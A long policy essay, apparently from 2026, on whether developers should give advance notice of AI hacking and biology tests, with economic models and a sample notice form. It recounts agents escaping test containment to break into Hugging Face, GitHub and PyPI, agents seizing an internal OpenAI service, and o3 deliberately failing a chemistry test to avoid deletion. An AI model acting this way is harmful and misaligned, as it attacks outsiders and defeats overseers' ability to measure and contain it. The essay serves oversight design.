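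AISI could have given a warning, because it knew on 25 July that its agents would be online. It was also running a much riskier kind of test. Agents acted against outsiders in about one in 12 of its runs, and in nine of the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the runs that Anthropic reviewed, the rate of break-ins was about one in 23,500. The models and tasks differed, so the size of this gap doesn't mean much. Still, a rule that required notice only for hacking tests with deliberate internet access would cover a large share of the foreseeable danger while applying to few tests.

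OpenAI had good reason to worry about the test, though it did not expect its agents to reach Hugging Face. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using one of OpenAI's internal services as a message board during an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of that service, and it took the service offline. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet the next day.

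If OpenAI had been required to notify an outsider before restarting a test whose containment had failed, the outsider could have asked what had gone wrong and what had changed, which might have delayed the restart by a few days. But OpenAI's incident-response managers didn't yet know how significant the message board was, so they might honestly have replied that they had fixed the problem. Agents had also reached the internet during training in late May, and a rule about evaluations would not cover training.

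### A phone number and a second pair of eyes

Notice could still help after something goes wrong. If a national cyber agency had held a confidential list of hacking tests, with a contact for each, investigators could have asked who was running autonomous agents on the weekend of 11 July. The list might have been long, because developers run these tests constantly. But Hugging Face had other clues, including the name of an OpenAI system its investigation had found. With that name and a phone number for OpenAI's test team, it might have identified the attacker days earlier.

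By then the break-in was over, so Hugging Face would have gained little protection. OpenAI would have gained more, because agents were still breaking into its systems on 19 July. The list would have been useless in Anthropic's case, because the two organisations the company first reached hadn't noticed the intrusions and wouldn't have called anybody.

Quick reporting would have done more there. Anthropic's first incidents were in April and Google's were in May, both in tests run by Irregular. If someone had read the April logs at the time and told Irregular, the firm could have cut the internet connection before Gemini's test began.

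A notice could also prompt someone to check the test environment. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the machines Irregular provided were connected, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding between the two firms. If both firms had been required to sign a form stating whether the test machines could reach the internet and who had checked, someone might have tried to open a public website from one of the machines and found the problem within a minute. The form would not have helped if that person had copied the answer from the test's description.

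Someone who hasn't worked on the test should probably do the check, since Anthropic and Irregular held the same false belief. The check would also have to be quick, because Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing. It probably wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents got past the company's network controls through a flaw that nobody had known about.

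Irregular now says that testers should recheck the names of invented companies before every run, since someone may have registered a website under one of those names since the last check. The check would sometimes identify whom to warn, but the tester should then choose another name instead.

### How security testers get permission

For decades, companies have paid outsiders to attack their computers in exercises called penetration tests. The tester first gets written permission from the owner. A 2008 guide to security testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes a template for the agreement, which covers the systems the testers may attack, the schedule, the addresses they will connect from, whom to call, and what to do if something breaks. If the owner's staff see an attack from one of those addresses, they can call the contact to check whether it is the test.

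Hosting companies also used to want notice, because a test of one customer's system might disturb others on the same machines. Microsoft dropped its requirement for advance approval in 2017, and Amazon later did the same for many of its cloud services. Both still restrict tests that flood a network with traffic, which are the most likely to hurt bystanders. Restricting the riskiest tests without requiring notice of routine ones seems a good model for AI.

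Some tests work only if the defenders don't know about them. An EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms, which has applied since January 2025, requires certain banks to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems. The authorities approve the scope beforehand and a small team inside the bank knows about the test, but the staff who defend its systems do not. Confidential notice can therefore keep a test secret from the defenders while still allowing someone to call it off.

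AI tests differ from penetration tests, in which the tester knows the target and its owner has agreed. AISI had authority over its own simulated network but not over GitHub, which later confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. If AISI had asked first, GitHub could have refused or offered an isolated copy of its site. The scope was also incomplete because AISI told the agents which networks they could attack but not what they could do with their internet access.

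### Who should be told?

Telling every possible target would be useless. The owners of the 9,000 or so targets that Anthropic's research model scanned could not have acted on a message saying that an AI agent might attack them that week. Such messages could also lead security staff to dismiss a criminal's attack as a test, and criminals could claim to be testers. Anyone who receives a notice should treat an attack as real until the named contact confirms it is a test, and should block even a confirmed test if it is doing damage.

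Infrastructure providers are a better choice to notify when agents will have internet access. There are few of them, and models seem to end up on the same ones. The 2026 cases involved Hugging Face, GitHub and PyPI, the public registry where Anthropic's model published its package. A tester could agree in advance with perhaps a dozen such platforms on how to label its accounts and whom to call. This would have helped GitHub link the fake accounts to AISI, provided AISI could tell GitHub which traffic was its own. Platforms can also catch some problems without notice, as PyPI's automatic security systems did when they removed the malicious package.

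A national cyber agency is the natural recipient for all other notices, because victims may already report attacks to it and it can keep a list of tests secret. It would need staff to take calls at weekends, when much of the Hugging Face attack took place. It would also need to work with foreign agencies, since an Israeli firm tested American models and a British institute's agents acted on an American website.

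The duty to give notice should fall on whoever runs the test. If it applied only to developers, it would not cover AISI, the only tester in these cases that clearly had a hazard to announce.

### What changed afterwards

Most of the changes are to containment and monitoring. AISI now has to justify each case of giving agents internet access, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring that can block forbidden actions. Anthropic promised continuous monitoring of its test records and stricter checks on outside testing firms. Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to the firm's testing.

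OpenAI has restricted its research systems' internet access, alongside its wider monitoring of training and tests. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert from the monitoring is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That warning would have been more useful than any notice to Hugging Face, but the estimate is OpenAI's own. The company also let the run continue after an alert on 27 June, so the duty to pause may matter more than the monitoring.

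Other responses concern what happens after an incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. The Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta questioning its containment of models and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. The White House's voluntary framework for hacking tests is about measuring what models can do.

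None of the measures that the companies and AISI announced includes a promise to tell a cyber agency, a platform or a possible target before a test. The closest is OpenAI's review of how it works with outside testers, which covers how the two sides agree on a test's scope, requests for internet access, conditions for stopping and how to report incidents. Irregular also plans to document each test's set-up with its customers. Both steps would make a developer and its tester more likely to notice if they disagree about whether a test has internet access, but the owner of the website with the unlucky name would still get no warning.

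## Would notice discourage testing, leak information or slow safety work?

A developer that has to announce its tests might run fewer of them. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, mostly with ordinary products. A company that must tell customers about any faults it finds in a product may choose to do less testing.

### Why a company might choose not to know

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that disclosure rules can discourage testing. A seller that may keep its test results secret will test its product and disclose the results, but a seller that must disclose them won't test.

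For example, suppose a new AI model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The developer will earn $100 million if customers know the model is safe, nothing if they know it is dangerous, and $50 million if nobody knows which it is. A test costs $1 million and always gives the right answer.

Suppose first that the developer can test in secret and publish only what it likes. If outsiders assumed that a silent developer hadn't tested, it would earn $50 million by staying silent. It could then test, publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one, which would earn it $74 million on average after paying for the test. But outsiders can work this out, so they treat silence as a bad result, and a silent developer earns nothing. The developer now has to test, and it averages $49 million, which is $1 million less than if nobody had ever tested. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) describes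 a seller in this position as trapped by the market's expectations.

If the developer must publish every result, publishing none can only mean that it hasn't tested. The developer chooses not to test, because an untested model earns $50 million and a tested one earns $49 million on average.

Advance notice has the same effect, even if the developer is allowed to withhold the result. Readers will take silence after an announced test as bad news. If the developer announces no test, they can see that it hasn't run one.

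| Rule | Average earnings if the developer tests | Earnings if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and results can stay secret | $49 million | Nothing |
| Developer must publish every result | $49 million | $50 million |
| Developer must announce every test but can withhold results | $49 million | $50 million |

The result here depends on the test's $1 million cost, because the developer would be indifferent in the last two rows if the test were free. According to Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2006), tests are free in Matthews and Postlewaite's own model.

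AI developers can test secretly and cheaply, as Matthews and Postlewaite's model assumes. The model also assumes that customers notice when a seller publishes no results and draw the right conclusion, which fits AI less well. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, point out that customers often don't, and that restaurants have usually kept their hygiene reports private until the law required disclosure. Someone who uses an AI model to write emails has even less reason to look for its virology score, because the danger falls mostly on other people. Secrecy therefore probably produces less testing and disclosure than Matthews and Postlewaite predict, which leaves less for a notice rule to discourage.

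Developers also need test results to build their models, so they won't stop testing altogether. They are more likely to skip an extra test that could only bring bad news. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

### What if some developers really haven't tested?

Polinsky and Shavell allow for companies that stay silent because testing would cost them too much. Suppose half the developers in the example stay silent for this reason. The other half test, and half of those get a bad result and hide it. One in three silent developers then has a safe model, so silence is worth about $33 million. A developer that tests gets an average of about $67 million before the cost of the test, because it gets $100 million if the result is good and $33 million if it hides a bad one. Developers that can hide a bad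 result therefore have reason to pay up to about $33 million for a test, and mandatory disclosure removes that incentive.

In the full model, companies still have some reason to test under mandatory disclosure, because knowing the risk helps them set a price. But they test less than under voluntary disclosure, and either rule can be better for society. The two rules have the same effect if companies must compensate customers for all harm, however careful they were, because customers then stop worrying about the risk. Such liability wouldn't stop a notice rule from discouraging AI testing, because no developer could pay for all the harm caused by a pandemic.

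Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favorable to mandatory disclosure. He finds that sellers who are free to stay silent have too much reason to investigate, so a rule that reduces testing may only be eliminating wasteful tests. Two of his assumptions are doubtful for AI. He assumes that the seller captures the whole benefit of a sale, but much of the benefit of a test for dangers goes to people who never buy the model. He also assumes that buyer and seller know equally little at the start, but an AI developer surely knows more after months of training. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result when the owner knows more to begin with.

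A company that runs many tests could publish only the good results. But Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, finds that a company whose research nobody can observe does more of it and discloses everything, because readers who expect ten results and see seven will suspect that the other three were bad. Mandatory disclosure can therefore do harm by reducing research that benefits society. This argument holds only if readers know roughly how many results to expect. An AI company may run tens of thousands of tests, and outsiders could not tell whether seven published results were most of them or hardly any. Henry also identifies cases where the company withholds evidence, and mandatory disclosure looks better in those cases.

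### When the regulator is watching

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) has the model closest to an AI developer's position. Tests are free, and the company can run them until a deadline, when a regulator decides whether its product may stay on the market. The company and the regulator would both withdraw a product they knew to be unsafe, but the regulator is more willing to withdraw one when they are unsure. Testing may settle whether the product is safe, and the longer it continues without an answer, the less safe the product looks.

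Suppose the regulator wants to be 80% sure that a model is safe, while the developer would settle for 30%. Both start out 85% sure, and inconclusive tests bring them down to 80%. If the regulator can see the tests, the developer has a good reason to stop testing, because further tests might leave everyone only 60% sure, and the regulator would then ban a model that the developer still wanted to sell. If further tests proved the model dangerous, the developer would want to withdraw it too.

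If the tests are hidden, the developer can keep testing. It reports any proof of danger it finds and otherwise says nothing. The regulator is also better off, because it would have allowed the model anyway and now hears about the clearest dangers.

Secrecy is worse for the regulator when the two sides nearly agree. A developer that wanted to be 55% sure might keep testing while the regulator watched, because it would have less to lose from an inconclusive result. Hiding the tests would then only help it keep a model on the market that the regulator would have banned. Herresthal expects trial registries to improve regulators' decisions in such cases, but to harm both sides when they disagree widely.

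*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) counts more heavily against notice. In its model, a seller chooses what evidence to gather and pays for it. The buyer always does at least as well when the gathering is hidden as when it is visible. If evidence and certification are cheap enough, the seller gathers evidence anyway.

Herresthal's assumptions suit AI fairly well, since testing costs developers little, and they face launch dates and probably accept more risk than a regulator would. But American law gives no agency a general power to withdraw an AI model, so an American developer has less to fear from a bad announced result than the company in Herresthal's model. If a company cared only about keeping its product on the market, safe or not, hiding its tests would not change the outcome.

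### Making some tests compulsory

The best response to these problems is to stop rewarding developers for not testing. If a regulator barred untested models in the first example, a developer that didn't test would earn nothing instead of $50 million, so it would test even if it had to announce the test and publish the result. In the main version of Herresthal's model, openness does no harm if the regulator starts out unwilling to allow the product, because the company then needs good evidence and can't lose by looking for it. A notice rule should therefore come with a minimum set of required tests.

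Even if tests are required, a developer that doesn't want to know the result can run them with little effort. It may also neglect capabilities it isn't required to test. Dranove and Jin describe research in which companies that must disclose one aspect of quality improve that aspect and cut back on others. If the required tests cover biology and hacking, a developer might put its best engineers on those and give little attention to whether its model can manipulate people.

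The list also can't include tests that nobody has thought of. An engineer who wonders whether a model can do something alarming should be able to test for it right away, and she is more likely to do so if she doesn't have to tell a regulator first. The risk of deterring tests is a good argument against requiring notice of every experiment, but a much weaker one against requiring notice of tests that the developer has to run anyway.

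### What a notice could give away

A notice that names a model reveals that the model exists, and a test date helps rivals guess when it will launch. If the notice describes the prompts and tools, rivals can copy them. A notice about a biology evaluation could do more serious harm by suggesting a method of attack to someone who hadn't considered it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out what its member firms think they can safely share about biological tests.

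| Who should see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the general field, the type of test, the models tested, a harmless sample task, the main findings and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | A full account of how someone might cause harm, detailed methods and results, and an outline of the elicitation |
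| Those responsible for preventing the harm, such as the developer and relevant agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private question sets |

Much of a useful notice could go in the public tier. For example, "We will give this model an automated test on troubleshooting laboratory work" wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. It is less clear whether elicitation belongs there. Many experts told the Forum that developers should disclose it publicly, but they didn't agree widely enough for the Forum to recommend it. The Forum suggests that developers might at least publish how many hours they spent on elicitation, or whether the model had tools. Outsiders could then spot some weak tests without seeing the details.

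The tiers are for reports on finished tests, and in many categories the right tier depends on the result, which a developer writing a notice doesn't have yet. Suppose the developer publicly announces a test of a named model on a particular family of viruses, and the test reveals a serious weakness. The Forum would keep the weakness private until the developer had fixed it, or for a set period such as 12 months. But readers would already know the model and the subject, and they would notice that the results were missing.

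Keeping notices confidential would largely prevent them from leaking information. The recipient could also publish every notice after the same interval, so that readers could not infer anything about the result from a delay. If that interval were a year, public criticism of the method would come too late to improve the test, so the recipient would have to be able to criticise the method in the meantime.

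The recipient also needs good security, because a collection of every developer's test plans would be valuable to rivals and foreign governments. A theft would do much less harm if the notices left out the test questions. The developer could file a hash of the questions instead, which would let the recipient check later that nobody had changed them.

The Forum's members are developers, so they have an interest in disclosing less. Even so, some experts it consulted want more transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense because other people will rely on that claim, and a published test plan would help them judge whether they should.

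### Would models learn to recognise the tests?

If test questions get into a later model's training data, the model may reproduce answers that it couldn't have worked out. This makes it look more capable than it is, which is at least a cautious error in a test for dangerous capabilities. Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, is more worrying because the model may deliberately do badly.

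O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes evidence that models can do both. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set. This shows that a model can hide an ability, though the note gave it an unusually direct reason to.

O'Brien also cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which Anthropic published in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but testers will find it harder to tell which results to doubt if models disclose less often that they have recognised a test.

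None of O'Brien's examples involves a published notice. Models already recognise most tests without one, presumably from clues such as an artificial setting or an oddly convenient task. A notice reading only "hacking test, second week of November" would add very little to those clues. Developers' system cards reveal far more about how they test.

A detailed notice could compromise a test that a developer reuses. The notice could enter the training data of the next model, though not of a model that had finished training before the notice was published. If it named the imaginary company that the model was supposed to hack, a later model might recognise the name. A model with internet access could also look up the notice during the test. This is a realistic worry for hacking tests, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to understand how their test was scored.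 Developers should keep the details confidential until they retire the test.

Replacing public questions with private ones can change what a test measures. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market with six developers and 13 benchmarks, in which language models played the developers and other institutions. When the benchmarks switched from public to private questions, the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction shrank on ten benchmarks and grew on three. It grew where the private questions gave more credit for skills that developers had already concentrated on. The simulation doesn't cover developers' internal danger tests or the effect of forcing them to disclose results, but its results are a reason to check that replacement questions test the same skills as the originals.

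Better ways of detecting evaluation awareness would probably help more than keeping notices secret. O'Brien recommends giving outside evaluators more time and deeper access, and keeping models' written reasoning readable, since it has supplied much of the evidence of deliberate underperformance.

### Waiting while the model is in use

Under a rule requiring two weeks' notice, staff who saw an alarming result would have to wait two weeks to run an unplanned follow-up test. If their colleagues could keep using the model in the meantime, the rule would restrict testing a dangerous model more than using it. OpenAI publicly warned about Astra's hacking ability about a day after reaching its conclusion. Requiring notice before the last few tests could have delayed that warning by two weeks.

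Developers can avoid this delay if the rule lets them file a notice and start the test at once. The dated plan still prevents them from changing the pass mark afterwards. Outsiders can't improve the plan before the test begins, but they can read it during the test and ask for a better one before the developer relies on the result. A waiting period makes more sense for a trial with human volunteers, which the developer has to organise weeks ahead anyway.

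Even filing first could be too slow in an emergency. If engineers think a model has escaped its test environment, they should find out what it can do before filing. An exemption could let them start immediately and file within a day, with a short explanation. Similarly, in aviation, the usual seven days' notice of airspace restrictions doesn't apply in emergencies. The exemption should change only the deadline, because if emergency tests never had to be filed, a developer could call any embarrassing test an emergency and leave no record of it.

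### Small developers and busy regulators

If a full test plan takes a day to write, 25 plans take five working weeks. That is little time for a company with hundreds of researchers, but at a start-up with one safety engineer it could take up more than a third of the time available for safety work over three months. In research that Dranove and Jin summarise, the economist Boyan Jovanovic found that when companies stay silent only because disclosure is expensive, forcing them to disclose does society more harm than good. A small developer might also respond by dropping every test that the law didn't require.

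A size threshold, like the one California uses for its heavier duties, would spare most of these companies. But it could also exempt a small company that builds a specialised biology model that is dangerous despite needing little computing power. A one-page notice for the few tests most relevant to such a model would be a reasonable compromise.

The regulator's workload depends mostly on what counts as one notice. If ten developers each filed 25 notices a quarter, it would receive 1,000 a year. About five experts could review them at a day per notice, though they would need to know biology and hacking as well as AI. If developers had to report every evaluation run instead, nobody would read most of the notices.

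Notices that nobody reads can do harm. If a test turns out to have revealed a danger, the developer can say it told the regulator about the test, and the public may wrongly believe someone was checking. Software could at least match notices to results and flag any that are missing, leaving experts free to judge methods.

An AI regulator could also have developers keep sealed records of their exploratory tests and open a few at random. This wouldn't work for warnings about live hacking tests, because someone has to read those before the test starts. Herresthal considers a similar arrangement in a version of her model where the regulator sees the company's private findings only some of the time. When the two disagree widely and the regulator starts out willing to allow the product, the regulator does best to look often enough to catch some of what the company hides, but not so often that the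 company stops testing. It should look less often as the disagreement widens.

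## What would a workable rule look like?

A notice rule could leave most testing private and cover only the few tests that affect a developer's decisions or could hurt outsiders. The design below illustrates one such rule. It is not a recommendation, and no government or researcher has proposed it in this form. Its deadlines and numbers are examples. The paperwork increases with the stakes, as it does for research reactor experiments.

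| Activity | What the developer does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory run | Logs it automatically | As the run starts |
| Planned testing | Files a programme listing the tests, alarm thresholds and decision rules | First day of each quarter |
| Test for credit | Files a short notice for one test on one version of a model | Any time before the test starts |
| Test that could reach outside systems | Files a hazard notice and gets a second party to check the test environment | Three days to two weeks before |

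Developers' safety policies already contain much of what would go into the programme. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the things these policies cover, along with a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities. The programme would turn those commitments into a dated list of tests.

A workable rule would bar a developer from citing a test result as evidence of safety if it gave no advance notice of the test, but would still require it to act on an alarming result.

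The three days before a hazardous test give the second party time to check whether the test machines can reach the internet. The second party should be independent of both the developer and any testing firm, and the notice should name it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25% for outside vetting of its test protocols, partly because the company promised to seek advice only "as deemed appropriate". The paper recommended that the company name the outside organisations and have them validate the protocol instead of just contributing information.

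### A sample notice

Suppose a developer wants credit for a hacking test on a model it is about to release. It sends this notice to a government testing institute, which keeps it confidential.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Timing | Filed 8 March, 09:00; test starts at 10:00; results due 22 March |
| Contact | The engineer in charge, with a phone number |
| Model version | Checkpoint 31, with its checksum; the version planned for release |
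| Programme entry | Test 7 in the programme filed on 1 January, with the same alarm threshold |
| Claim the result would support | The model can't break into a mid-sized company's network on its own |
| Tasks | 12 simulated networks, with a hash of the task files |
| Grounds for dropping a task | Its standard solution doesn't work |
| Elicitation | Safeguards off; command line and coding tools; eight hours per attempt; 60 staff hours spent on prompts |
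| Number of runs | Ten runs, making 120 attempts; one success is enough to count a network as broken |
| Reference model | A model already known to have this ability must break at least nine networks with the same set-up |
| Result that would change the decision | Three or more networks broken: the developer postpones release and strengthens its safeguards |
| Inconclusive result | Fewer than three broken, but the reference model falls short or more than 12 attempts crash |
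| Earlier runs | 30 logged runs of this test or close variants on this model; at most two networks broken |
| Internet access | None; an engineer from another team tried to open an outside website and couldn't |

The "earlier runs" entry shows why the programme matters. The developer set the alarm threshold at three on 1 January, before checkpoint 31 existed. Without that date, a sceptical reader would wonder whether the developer picked three because the model had broken two networks in rehearsal and the developer expected it to pass.

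Some of the fields come from published checklists. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) says a tester should settle the intended claim and the criteria for excluding tasks in advance, among other things. The inconclusive category is modeled on a preregistered experiment on simulated economies, *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Its decision rule had a separate category for results that were neither a pass nor a clear failure, and the researchers had to state what had prevented a verdict and what would resolve the question. Without this category, a developer might report a broken test as a reassuring result.

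The number of runs is hard to judge because ten attempts at one network provide less information than single attempts at ten networks. Kaur gives a standard correction, n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where n is the number of attempts, m is the number per task and ρ is how closely attempts at the same task resemble each other. With ten attempts per task and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 120 attempts are worth about 63 independent ones. Kaur also warns that an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adjusting each to the last reply, has run only one trial.

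How much evidence the institute should want depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose it thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and that the model is equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable. By Kaur's reasoning, it should want a result that is at least 100 times as likely to come from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. If an acceptable model misbehaves once in 200 prompts and a dangerous one once in 100, a test with a fixed list of prompts would need 915 harmless answers in a row to meet that standard. If both rates were ten times lower, it would need 9,204. But three failed attacks by skilled teams would be enough if such teams succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones.

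A hazard notice needs to give the hours when agents will be online, what they may do there, the addresses and account names they will use, and a phone number that someone will answer at night. The notice goes to the national cyber agency and the few platforms the agents are likely to use.

### Forty thousand runs, twelve notices

Suppose the developer makes 40,000 runs a year, or 10,000 a quarter, as in the earlier example. It releases two models and relies on three tests for each, covering biology, hacking and AI research. It also runs two other tests in which agents have internet access. It files four programmes, six notices for credit and two hazard notices, a total of 12 filings.

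At ten runs per test, the eight notices for individual tests cover 80 runs, or 0.2% of the total. The programmes describe the rest of the planned testing, and unplanned testing appears only in the log. If each programme takes a week to write and each of the eight notices takes a day, the developer spends 28 working days a year on them, about an eighth of one employee's time.

The total depends heavily on how many tests the developer relies on. If it wanted credit for all 25 of its tests on both models, it would file 56 notices. It could file fewer than 12 by relying on very few tests, which is why the rule needs a minimum set of required tests.

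### When a test doesn't go to plan

Suppose the engineers find on the first morning that two of the 12 networks are faulty. They file a numbered **amendment** before continuing, and the original notice stays on record. The amendment must also address the threshold, because breaking three networks is harder when only ten are working. The developer could replace the faulty networks or lower the threshold to two.

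The simulated economies experiment shows that this is practical. The researchers filed three numbered amendments, each before the runs it governed. One was needed because a model provider rejected a planned setting, another corrected inconsistencies in the plan, and the third covered faults in the protocol and allowed a limited re-run.

A failed run stays in the log without a score. The engineers may repeat it, but they must give the reason and keep any partial results. Otherwise, they could stop a run when the model was about to break its third network and call it a crash. Three broken networks count as an alarm even if many of the other attempts failed.

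In an emergency, engineers can start testing at once and file notice within a day. The developer can use the result as evidence of danger but not of safety, so it gains nothing by calling an ordinary test an emergency. If the test could reach outside systems, the engineers must still phone the cyber agency and have someone check the connection before starting. These steps might take half an hour, and people are most likely to skip them in an emergency.

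### How to get around it

A determined developer could still cheat by copying the model to machines that aren't logged and rehearsing there until it found a weak set-up to name in its notice. The reference model makes this harder, because if the developer took away the tools, the reference model would probably fail too and the test would be inconclusive. But a developer could choose an unusually strong reference model that passes even with poor tools.

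The developer could also hide a run in the log by labelling it as routine training. Suppose an inspector checks 300 of the year's 40,000 runs at random. If the developer has mislabelled 1% of all runs, the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If it has hidden only a single test of ten runs, the chance is about 7%. Checking 300 of the roughly 4,800 runs on the three subjects the developer relies on would raise that chance to almost half, provided the false label doesn't also hide the subject.

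The rule depends on employees to catch unlogged runs, which they could report as a clear breach. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, also recommends stronger protection for industry whistleblowers.

### Three alternatives

A government might do better to drop advance notice and require developers to report every result afterwards. This would be simpler, cause no delays and cover tests that nobody had planned. The log already collects most of the necessary information. But the developer would see each score before deciding what it meant, so if the model broke into four networks, the developer could say that it had always considered five to be the danger level. Reporting afterwards would also be too late to protect a company whose systems the model had already attacked.

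**Tests by an outside body** are the best way to deal with rehearsal, provided the body writes new questions and keeps the scores. If the body belongs to a government, officials also learn of a dangerous result early. But outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) agrees with METR that testing then is too late for risks from internal use. It adds that the danger can depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Outside testers can also endanger bystanders, as AISI's agents did, so they would need to file hazard notices too.

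Permanent embedded evaluators could learn more than an inspector with a log, because they could ask the engineers why they ran a test. How much they learn depends on the terms of their access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to checkpoints, source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs".

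The pilots are short and cover specific questions. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. This is the closest of the four pilots to an audit of a test programme, but it covers behaviour such as deception, not biology or hacking.

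*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that if Apollo is approached by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would discourage employees from telling Apollo about a hidden test. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but finds that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

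Evaluators also need to be free to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and said it reserves the right to approve reports only when it hasn't worked with the evaluator before. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve whole reports.

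The table compares the options on the four purposes of notice.

| Purpose | Graded notice | Report all results afterwards | Outside body runs tests | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest record | Good for tests for credit; otherwise relies on the log | Broad, but the developer can choose the threshold late | Excellent for its own tests, none for in-house ones | Good if they can see all test records |
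| Outside scrutiny of methods | Some, often after the test has begun | Only after the test | Strong, since outsiders choose the method | Strong within the agreed scope |
| Warning people at risk | Yes, if someone foresees the danger | None | Only if the body gives notice itself | Only if they may contact outsiders |
| Time for governments to prepare | Some, from the quarterly programme | Little | Good if the body is public and tests early | Depends on whether they report to government |

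The options can also be combined. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to check the log, and an outside body could supply the tasks for the most important tests.

### Who should write the details?

A legislature could require developers to "give adequate notice of important tests", or put all 14 fields of the sample notice into law. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to choose between broad principles and specific rules. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They suit risks that regulators understand well, where it is clear what a company should do. When a company's interests differ from the public's, a government needs either specific rules or close oversight.

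By these criteria, some parts of a notice rule should be more specific than others. Schuett and colleagues think reporting duties can already be quite specific, because governments have a fairly clear idea of what information they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. They would keep requirements for evaluation methods abstract, even in voluntary standards, because the science is young and the best way to elicit one model's abilities may not work on another.

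The law could set out who must give notice, of which tests, to whom and by when. The regulator would write the notice form and could add a field without waiting for the legislature. The developer would fill in the prompts, tools and number of runs, under a general duty to seriously try to draw out the model's abilities. Schuett and colleagues expect rules to become more specific as good practice emerges, but American nuclear regulation became less specific from the 1990s, after detailed requirements had proved burdensome without preventing major accidents.

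The hardest part is deciding who sets the alarm thresholds. A developer may set its own too high, but a regulator may not know enough to set them. *Certified Safe* divides the work between the two, using the FAA as a model. While the model is training, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. A notice rule could use a similar split for the quarterly programme, with the developer proposing thresholds and the regulator recording any objections.

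Full approval would demand much more of the regulator. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that someone would have to specify what makes a model ready for release and create reliable experiments to prove it. The regulator would also need time. America's 1938 drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. An approval authority with too few staff must either delay products or let them through. If an office that only receives notices has too few staff, testing continues and the notices go unread. This is less disruptive but much easier to overlook.

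Reading the notices wouldn't take many people. Ten developers like the one above would file 120 notices a year. The work would come to 360 days, or less than two full-time jobs, if we allow three days for each programme, two for each notice for credit (including a comparison with the results), one for each hazard notice and ten for checking each developer's log. But no two people could cover virology, hacking, machine learning and statistics between them, and answering a phone around the clock takes about five people. A team of ten or so seems more realistic, though a smaller one would do if the cyber agency already has someone on duty at night.

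A serious incident would need more. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A regulator could use AI to sort notices and search logs, but it would still need people who could catch what the AI missed.
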